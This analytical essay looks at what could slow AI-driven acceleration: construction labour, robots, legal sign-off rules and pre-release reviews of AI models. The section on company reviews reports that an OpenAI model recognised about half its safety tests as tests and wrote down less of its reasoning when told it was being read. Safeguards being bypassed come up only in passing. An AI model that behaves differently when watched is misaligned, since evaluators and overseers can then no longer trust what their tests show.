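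METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

This is strong evidence that AI now speeds up research, but much weaker evidence that software can replace data centres. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute may still have been growing. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the progress would have continued with a fixed number of chips.

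The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may also have contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI found that their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models on three measures, but there was no acceleration on a fourth. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

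Anthropic's public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check, but said publishing the details would give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team also had some disagreements.

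### The human steps that remain

Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. By August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's measured AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but AI wasn't fully autonomous in any area. McCandlish summarised METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

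In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. The remaining human work could explain this gap. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and did not speed up the other 45%, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. But the staff may have overestimated their gains. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had made a similar criticism of an earlier Anthropic survey in May, citing its small sample and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

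Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, makes the same Amdahl's law point about programming. A reader calculated that if researchers spend half their time on other work, even instant coding could at most double their output.

These limits may not last. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It also found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

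Developers could also keep some steps for people, such as approving the largest training runs. Suppose they permanently reserved 1% of research tasks, and all human researchers could move to those tasks. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research could reach about 130,000 times its all-human level, and with σ near zero it could reach 100 times that level. If only the few people who approve training runs today could approve them, and σ were near zero, research could go no faster than they approved runs.

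## Could AI and robots take over the physical work?

Even if AI research advanced rapidly on existing chips, people or robots would still have to build new data centres. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could take over that work too. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It calls the paper a rough research note and has limited confidence in its numbers.

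| Stage | What changes | Estimated gain | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI plans the work and instructs the people who do it | About 10 times today's physical output, once | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots do all physical work, including making robots | Robots double in about a year at first, then faster | Output of today's factories, price of humanoid robots |
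| Nanotechnology | Very small machines build things and copy themselves | Doubling in days or weeks | Breeding rates of fruit flies and rats |

Forethought expects machines to take over physical work after mental work. The tasks in an AI laboratory are less varied than those in mines, factories and building sites. Companies already have written records of mental work, but recording physical work is expensive. The feedback loop would also be slower for physical work, because AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology doubles perhaps every one to four years. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to make a million robots.

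### AI-directed crews

The first stage needs little more than phones, cameras and earpieces. AI would watch each worker, advise them in real time and coordinate the crews. Forethought multiplies three gains:

1. Workers become about twice as productive, as AI helps average workers match the best, who produce 1.5 to 2 times the average within a firm.
2. Firms become about three times as productive, because leading firms outproduce average ones by about that much.
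3. The number of manual workers doubles, as people whose office jobs AI has taken move into physical work.

The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. The first two gains probably overlap, since leading firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers. Leading firms also have better machines, which workers elsewhere wouldn't get from an earpiece. The third gain would come slowly in the licensed trades, for the reasons given earlier.

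On a building site, AI can mostly reduce the time workers spend on things other than building. Suppose an electrician spends four hours of a ten-hour shift installing cable and six hours walking, waiting for other trades, looking for materials and redoing mistakes. If better planning halves those six hours, the same work takes seven hours and hourly output rises 43%. If planning removed them completely, hourly output would be 2.5 times as high. Any further gain would require faster installation, through quicker manual work or better tools.

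A 43% productivity gain would cut the site work for a gigawatt campus from 17 million hours to about 12 million. That saves only about $500 million out of $44 billion, but the same workforce could build ten campuses in the time it now takes to build seven.

The measured results are less encouraging. In one experiment, 100 craft workers and 219 students assembled a full-size model of a building's pipes, ducts and wiring. Headsets that displayed information in front of their eyes made them worse at noticing hazards, especially when the display was crowded. In a mixed-reality experiment with 105 construction students, an AI assistant helped them notice approaching drones sooner, but they laid bricks more slowly. A better-designed assistant might avoid these problems, but the results show that instructions compete for a worker's attention, an effect that Forethought's multiplication leaves out.

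Many firms also lack the digital records that AI would use for planning. In a survey of 1,000 building professionals by Bluebeam, which sells software to the industry, 27% used AI in their operations, 52% still used paper during design and 43% relied on physical signatures (ASCE, 2025). According to Construction Briefing, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics has suggested that people may be overstating what generative AI can do for construction.

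The best opportunity for AI may be in training newcomers. Boyd Worsham, who runs a national construction-training organisation, said in AJC's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) that data-centre jobs overwhelm even someone with 45 years in the industry, and that contractors put complete beginners on them. An AI assistant that tells beginners what to do next and checks their work from photographs could free some of the experienced electricians who now supervise them.

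### What robots do on building sites in 2026

Most construction robots do one repetitive job. In July 2026 the toolmaker DeWalt began selling DALE, a robot that drills holes in concrete floors for the supports that hold server racks, pipes and cables. *Revolutionizing Construction* (2026), an announcement from August Robotics, which developed DALE with DeWalt, reports that in a year-long pilot the robots drilled more than 230,000 holes, at up to ten times the usual speed, and saved 190 weeks across 26 phases of data-centre construction.

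That is about 8,800 holes and seven weeks per phase. At ten holes an hour, a person would take 880 hours to drill them. Chmura estimated that a 64-megawatt building takes 1.1 million hours of labour, so drilling would be less than 1% of the labour even if a phase needed only a tenth of those hours. The robot can still save weeks when pipefitters have to wait for the holes, although a builder could save some of those weeks by hiring more people to drill. The makers don't report how much sooner the data centres opened.

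August Robotics' other machine, Lionel, marks floors to show where things should go. It has covered more than 300 million square feet, according to The Robot Report. Some of that was in exhibition halls, so the figure overstates its use in construction.

Solar farms are better suited to robots because the same panel goes into the same kind of frame thousands of times. At the Bellefield project, four Maximo robots each placed more than one panel a minute, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the rate of traditional methods. At 60 panels an hour, each robot would therefore need two or three people. The company expects 400 to 500 panels a shift, according to PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these*.

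The solar-powered campus described earlier would need 5.2 gigawatts of panels, or about 8.7 million 600-watt panels. At Maximo's best rate, crews would need about 360,000 hours to place them instead of roughly 700,000, and electricians would still have to wire them.

Investors are now backing larger machines. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that SoftBank supported a $200 million funding round for Gravis Robotics, and describes equipment from Bedrock Robotics that fits on top of heavy machinery. Digging suits automation because the machine already supplies the force, so software only has to replace the driver. Pipefitting is further behind because people usually still cut, carry and line up the pipe, although machines can weld or fuse a joint.

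Robots are weakest at the work that takes up much of an electrician's day. Cable bends unpredictably, connections often sit behind other equipment where the worker has to feel for them, and fault-finding is different each time. Builders can avoid some of this by assembling electrical rooms in factories, or by designing the building for robots. All3, a London start-up, plans an early commercial test of the second approach on a housing project in Koblenz, Germany, in early 2027. According to Boston 25 News' *AI is moving onto the construction site*, All3 says its buildings can cost up to 30% less and take up to half the time, though people will still do some of the work. Data centres should be easier than housing, because their halls repeat and don't need to look different from one another.

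### Better brains or better bodies

How fast robots improve depends partly on whether software or hardware is holding them back. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks today's humanoid robots aren't very useful mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI would improve robots that already exist. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars, thinks the hardware falls short too, because human hands have a far better sense of touch and a human body works for decades without replacement parts. Durability matters because a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, even if its software is good.

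Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, agrees with Cotra. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published in AI Frontiers, he argues that AI capable of mental work could also do physical work, because the machines it would need are relatively straightforward to build.

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of handling tasks that he judged beyond current robots. Within a few months the start-up Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them using simple grippers, which suggests that software, rather than hardware, had been the obstacle. But most of these tasks were light household jobs, and a robot can succeed in a demonstration without being reliable enough for a building site. Lee points out that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that the remaining cases took far longer than people expected.

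Production of humanoid robots is small but growing. Forethought wrote in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 in total. The Chinese company Unitree alone shipped more than 5,000 that year. According to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Epoch AI considers production of 5 to 15 million a year plausible by 2030 under aggressive assumptions, and finds that mature kinds of robot have doubled in number every 10 to 16 months. From 10,000 in 2026, production that doubled every 13 months would reach about 130,000 in 2030. To reach 5 million, it would have to double about every five months.

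Building data centres wouldn't take millions of robots, however. A gigawatt campus takes about 4,100 full-time workers for two years. If one robot working day and night could replace three people, about 1,400 robots could build the campus in the same time. Even a modest production line could supply the industry, so in the first few years the robots' ability to do the work matters more than how many are made.

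### Costly to automate, or impossible

Some economists expect people to keep certain jobs even after machines become able to do them. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from a world in which AI can do any job if it gets enough compute. The amount done of each kind of work is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human work, Q is the compute used on the job, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. For physical jobs, Restrepo counts energy as part of Q.

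Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay the same size while everything else grows. Once compute is abundant, machines do all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy. People may keep some supplementary work because the compute is more valuable elsewhere.

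This doesn't help the case for a lasting cap, because building data centres and power plants is bottleneck work, which Restrepo's argument implies machines will eventually do. But the argument also assumes that compute grows without limit, and a shortage of electricians would prevent that. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, make the related criticism that future models should account for where the compute comes from.

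Restrepo's formula still helps separate work that is expensive to automate from work that can't be automated. Suppose a robot can do an electrician's job for $1,000 an hour, the electrician costs $100, and the robot's cost falls 30% a year. The robot becomes cheaper after about six and a half years, or after less than three and a half if a shortage triples the electrician's cost to $300. A shortage therefore speeds up the automation that would relieve it, unless α is infinite, in which case no wage is high enough to make the robot worthwhile.

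The cost of automation can keep people in work for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year. They also pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI score was then 16%, as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more compute. By November 2026, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Their argument about cost now applies more strongly to physical work than to reasoning.

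Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, applies the distinction to physical jobs. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often have difficulty with tasks people find easy, such as walking and picking up objects, but need relatively little computation for tasks people find hard, such as mathematics. Bara therefore assigns a much higher α to physical work than to mental work, and an infinite α to some essential physical tasks.

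In Bara's example, an hour of mental work takes 10^14 calculations, an hour of physical work takes 10^21, and compute grows 22% a year. Machines could then do all the mental work after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92.

The 92-year figure appears to come from a unit error. Bara puts the world's AI capacity at about 10^22 calculations per second, but the example uses 10^22 per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the yearly total should be about 3 × 10^29. With that correction, there is enough compute for the physical work in the example after about six years.

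If α is infinite, no amount of compute makes up for it. Bara finds that workers in the essential physical jobs would then keep a fixed share of national income, half in the example. Output would still grow, at half the rate of compute, because Bara assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. With a value below 1, output would hit a ceiling, as in the weak-link models discussed earlier.

It is hard to see why α would be infinite for wiring a switchboard. Human bodies do the job on the energy from a few meals a day, so no law of physics forbids a machine from doing it. Lee's best argument is that steel doesn't heal as flesh does, so matching a human hand might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. That would delay automation, not prevent it. A law that reserves a task for people does make α infinite for as long as the law is in force.

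### How long the first doublings would take

Forethought estimates the robots' doubling time in two ways. The first starts with American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its buildings and machines, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does the work of six people earning $40,000 each. It produces $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of rapid factory construction raises this to between one and two years, and cheaper AI planning lowers it to about one. Forethought's appendix gives a more cautious estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

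Doubling would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. If the first three doublings took a year each, and the doubling time halved after every three, the number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

The third stage is much more speculative. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones, so Forethought infers that tiny machines could also reproduce quickly. But small organisms such as fruit flies grow from food that other organisms have already made, and they don't have to produce industrial equipment such as transformers.

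Binder models the start in more detail, using input-output tables (government records of what each industry buys from the others) to describe an American economy in which machines do all the work with today's methods. This economy could eventually double about once a year. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy makes too few machines and too much of everything else, and because power plants need a lot of capital. With factories running day and night and half of output reinvested, energy production takes 2.6 years to double if new plants work immediately, 4.3 years if they take six months to build, and 5.8 years if they take a year.

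Each extra year of waiting therefore adds about three years to the first doubling. If that pattern held beyond the range Binder modelled, the first doubling would take about twelve years with a three-year wait. Three years is realistic for anything that has to go through an American grid queue, and new gas turbines take longer. Binder's tables include the cost of complying with today's rules, but not the time that projects spend waiting for approval.

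Binder also starts counting when the economy can already automate all its labour. Before then, people would have to build the first robot factories, along with the power plants and chip factories that supply them. Converting car plants would help, because they already have buildings, permits and grid connections. Chips are harder, and in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects chip production to be the last part of AI's supply chain that machines take over and the part with the longest delays. Human crews would therefore probably do most of the building for the first doubling, and robots could do much of it for the second.

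Permits would still matter after robots had replaced the crews. If factories could double every year but each new one had to wait a fixed time, the growth rate g would satisfy

g = 0.69 × e^(−gτ)

where τ is the wait in years, and money is tied up while the owner waits. A two-year wait stretches the doubling time from one year to two, and a five-year wait stretches it to about three. Growth is slower but still exponential.

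A limit on the number of approvals is more serious. Suppose a country has 100 large sites and its officials can approve 20 more of about the same size each year. The number of sites would take five years to double, ten more to double again and another twenty to double a third time, no matter how fast robots build.

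## What happens when the law requires a person to sign off?

Approvals can limit the use of AI in the same way. If a doctor has to approve every prescription, there can't be more prescriptions than doctors have time to approve. A required signature is one of five ways Rinehart identifies of reserving work for people. The table gives Rinehart's US examples and adds what makes the required human hours grow.

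| What the law reserves to a person | Example | Human hours grow with |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Pharmacists and plumbers need a licence | Every job |
| Who must be present | Freight trains carry two crew members | Every hour the train runs |
| Who decides | A doctor makes the final diagnosis, even if AI summarised the evidence | Every decision |
| Who controls the machine | Airliners that mostly fly themselves have a pilot and copilot | Every hour in the air |
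| Who bears responsibility | Company officers certify regulatory filings | The number of companies |

Responsibility rules require the least human time. A finance chief certifies one annual report whether fifty accountants or fifty thousand AI agents prepared it, though someone who could go to prison over a false report will want to check it carefully. Crew rules require the same amount of human time for every hour of operation, however good the autopilot is.

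Rinehart estimates that around a fifth of jobs need formal certification. That figure overstates how much work is closed to AI, because licensed people spend much of their time on tasks that anyone may do. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimate that statutes block AI from 8% of labour time is a better guide.

How much a rule limits AI also depends on its wording. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2024 two-person train rule has exceptions, and a railway can apply to run trains with one person, as some European railways do. Rinehart counts seven states that in the past year passed laws requiring human involvement in insurance decisions. An Arizona law from 2025, for example, requires a medical director to review a claim before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. Software can still approve claims in seconds, so if an insurer refuses one claim in ten, the law requires a person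 to review only those claims.

Courts can also apply existing licensing rules to new technology. A federal court in North Carolina upheld the state's position that a drone operator who sells maps and models is surveying, which requires a licence. An appeals court agreed in 2024.

Rinehart's main example is a remark by Mark Zuckerberg, who imagined a fairer world in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart replies that a human lawyer would still have to file the motion. That is true for companies, which usually can't appear in American courts without a lawyer, but individuals may represent themselves, so they could sign and file what an AI had written.

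### One hour in ten

Suppose an engineer spends ten hours on each design, and one of those hours is a final check that the law requires. If AI does the other nine hours instantly, Amdahl's law limits the engineer to ten designs in the time one used to take. If the law lets the engineer check only one design in twenty, each hour of checking covers 200 hours of the old work, and the limit rises to 200 designs with the same AI.

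In general, output per professional can rise at most by a factor of

T / (f × s)

where T is the hours a case used to take, s is the hours a check takes, and f is the share of cases that someone checks. One hour is probably too low for s. An engineer who has done a design knows where its doubtful parts are, but one who receives a finished design from an AI has to look for them. If the check takes three hours, the limit is 3.3-fold when the engineer checks every design and 67-fold when the engineer checks one in twenty.

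Many professions won't reach these limits because demand will run out first. Few households would want more tax returns prepared if the price fell, for example. A sign-off rule restricts output only where people would buy much more of a service if it became cheaper, which seems more likely for medical advice than for house sales.

### When no law requires a person

Human effort may keep growing with the amount of work even where the law is silent. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of E decisions. A decision is novel if the AI can't predict what the person wants, and ν is the share of decisions that are novel. People spend time saying what they want, checking the results, correcting mistakes and dividing the task into pieces that the AI can handle. Each of these grows with the size of the task, so human effort is

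H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and telling the AI what to do takes one unit of effort per novel decision. With a weaker AI, a person spends 0.84 units per decision. With a stronger AI that catches most of its own mistakes, the person spends 0.36 units, 0.30 of them on instructions. Better AI therefore removes most of the checking and correcting but little of the instructing. With either AI, doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort.

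Liang concedes that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, which already make each kind of effort proportional to the size of the task. The least secure assumption is that the AI doesn't learn during a task, whereas a new colleague asks fewer questions as the weeks pass. If the chance that a decision needs human input were inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, 1,000 decisions would need about seven or eight inputs and 2,000 would need about eight. With a constant 30% chance, they would need 300 and 600.

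Liang's formula doesn't support the conclusion that human checks become rarer only slowly as AI improves. An AI that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more, a person has to check its work every 22 steps. An AI that gets 99.9% right needs a check only every 223 steps, about a tenth as often. Liang also says that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same engineering effort, so steady effort would soon make checks rare.

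The evidence is also dated. In one METR trial, which used AI tools from early to mid-2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. When METR tried again in 2026, the experiment became unreliable because programmers refused to work without AI.

Liang also models organisations in which people direct AI systems and must coordinate their work. For a task of 5,000 decisions, AI that makes each person ten times as fast shrinks the best team size from 100 people to 18, but the smaller team finishes in 55 units of time instead of 100. The model assumes that AI doesn't help people coordinate, which seems pessimistic.

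In the model, the checking cost c_v could fall towards zero as AI becomes more trustworthy. But if the law requires a person to inspect every result, c_v stays above zero even when the AI is perfect.

### Drug trials

Drug approval has both a legal and a physical gate. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA normally wants evidence from controlled trials. Liang notes that even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds, the trials would still take years.

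Suppose a company takes four years to find a drug and seven to test it in people, and the FDA takes one year to review the results. If AI made discovery instant, the total would fall from twelve years to eight. An instant FDA decision would save only one more year. Abolishing the approval law would remove the duty to run trials, but doctors and patients would still need some way to learn whether the drug worked.

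Trial length depends partly on how quickly the disease shows itself. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people in the main trial of their Covid vaccine in 2020 and had their final result in under four months, after 170 participants had fallen ill with Covid. Infections were common, so a large trial collected the necessary cases quickly. The FDA authorised the vaccine three weeks after the companies applied. Extra volunteers do less to shorten a trial for a disease like Alzheimer's, because patients decline over years.

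AI could still get more out of each trial. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. At d = 0.2 that is 400 patients, and at 0.4 it is 100, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many people. AI could also help choose which drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many new drugs without any change in the law.

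### Reviews of AI models

Governments and companies also review AI models before people can use them. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. A May draft had allowed 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", Tech Policy Press reports.

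Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

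The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official said the government had acted only after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, but Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

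The framework is formally voluntary, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight may not feel free to decline. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model for two weeks during the same period, and that the White House intends to keep the framework secret.

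Secrecy makes a review more disruptive because a developer can't plan for a shutdown with an unknown end. If it knows that testing will take 30 days, it can schedule other work for that time. De Mooy accepts that reviews before release are reasonable and proposes that the government publish the thresholds that trigger one, while keeping its tests classified. American export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with published limits on key length.

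Companies' own reviews have delayed models for longer than the government has. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the company withheld Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

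According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI also released an Astra model after safety testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. The company had paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that the model was extremely good at hacking. The testers found that the model recognised about half of its tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have also let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

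On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The start moved from November to January, and Anthropic may postpone it again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that outsiders can't check either date, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

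### Why a fixed wait costs more as progress speeds up

In a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a six-week delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the training run can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

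Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. This wait would have a larger effect if it continued, because it would apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Under generous assumptions, Lifland expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

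The faster AI improves, the more progress a fixed wait delays. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they used to, as METR estimated, a 30-day review delays as much progress as a 60-day review would have before. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which would make a 30-day review equivalent to an earlier one of 39 to 90 days.

The effect is stronger when a company can't use a model to build its successor until the wait is over. Suppose each model takes a fixed time to develop and then has to wait 75 days:

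| Time to develop each model | Time including the wait | How much longer |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 255 days | 1.4 times |
| 60 days | 135 days | 2.25 times |
| 14 days | 89 days | 6.4 times |

With this wait, a company can't produce more than about five generations a year, however good its AI researchers become. The example exaggerates the slowdown because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which may be why Lifland's estimates of it are much lower.

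Reviews that only delay public release, by contrast, don't slow the growth of capabilities, since the developer can use the model internally (ChinaTalk, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*). The developer does lose users and revenue, and the gap between what the public can use and what the laboratories have gets wider as progress speeds up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. The possible harm from releasing a flawed model also grows with its abilities, so the rising cost of review doesn't by itself justify a shorter one.

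### What sign-off is for

For ordinary professional work, the safety benefit of sign-off shrinks as AI improves. Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer spends an hour on each case and catches 70% of the mistakes. Checking every case takes 1,000 hours and catches 14 mistakes, or about 71 hours per mistake caught. If the AI can pick out the 50 most doubtful cases, and these contain half the mistakes, the reviewer catches seven in 50 hours, or about seven hours per mistake caught.

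If the AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, checking every case takes about 1,400 hours for each mistake caught. At $100 an hour, that costs about $140,000, which is worth paying to prevent a death but not to correct a tax form. Rules that require the same check for every case don't account for this difference.

Accountability doesn't depend on error rates in the same way. A doctor who signs a bad prescription can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, so the doctor has a reason to take care and the patient has somebody to blame. An AI system has no licence or money to lose, but the company behind it does, so legislators could hold the company responsible and drop the individual signature. Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes carelessly.

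Consent is the hardest purpose of sign-off to automate. A patient agrees to surgery and a county votes on a data centre because the decision belongs to the people who will live with the result, so more accurate predictions can't replace their agreement. But consent doesn't have to take much professional time, since a patient can agree in a few minutes once a person or an AI has explained the choice.

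### Will the gates last?

Some states are already relaxing their rules. In a trial that began in January 2026, Utah lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. The state left its medical licensing laws in place but agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company follows a contract on safety and privacy, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals.

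In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review. At those rates, the AI would renew about 66 of every 100 requests with a doctor's agreement and six or seven against a doctor's judgement. Doctors might disagree among themselves about some of those six or seven.

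Even if Utah removed the doctors from every recommended renewal, they would presumably still handle the other 28 requests in every 100. The number of renewals per doctor could then rise at most about 3.6-fold, and less if those 28 were the difficult ones.

The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said they were blindsided by the trial, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). Licensing boards are usually made up mostly of members of the profession, who know the dangers but also have a stake in keeping the work. Utah avoided that conflict by giving the decision to a separate office for AI policy. An agreement not to enforce a law is quick to make but also easy to end, and Utah grants these agreements for only one to three years.

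Signatures can also become a formality without any change in the law. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account. A signature that takes a second hardly limits output, but it also does little for safety. Liability discourages this, because professionals who expect to pay for their mistakes have a reason to read before signing.

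Reviews of AI models could become formalities too. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but thinks a determined company could probably game any requirement. As evidence, thezvi claims that Anthropic already writes one safety document to satisfy California law and another that it actually follows.

Differences between countries' rules put more pressure on some sign-off requirements than on others. A foreign company can't file a motion in an Ohio court or drive a freight train through Nebraska, so looser rules abroad do little to undermine American rules for that work. AI models cross borders easily, so American companies and officials worry that reviewing them will let China catch up.

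ChinaTalk thinks that worry is overstated. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They learn partly from released models, so they would have less to copy if American companies held models back for an extra six months. The argument is weaker for limits on research, which ChinaTalk expects to cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. Lifland disagrees that the United States can do enough alone, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

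## Why do forecasters disagree about how much this matters?

Forecasts of advanced AI run from 2027 to the second half of the century. People who give dates for AI often have different milestones in mind, as thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and this accounts for much of the spread. A shortage of electricians might hardly affect when AI surpasses the best AI researchers, but it might delay AI that could run a whole economy by years.

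### Research and office work

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

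METR's report on Anthropic did the most to change their minds. They calculate from it that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

The group then extended several trends. The trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. The trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI handles gives late 2027, and the trend in staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The project's full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulations that match METR's estimate. Most of these methods rely on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

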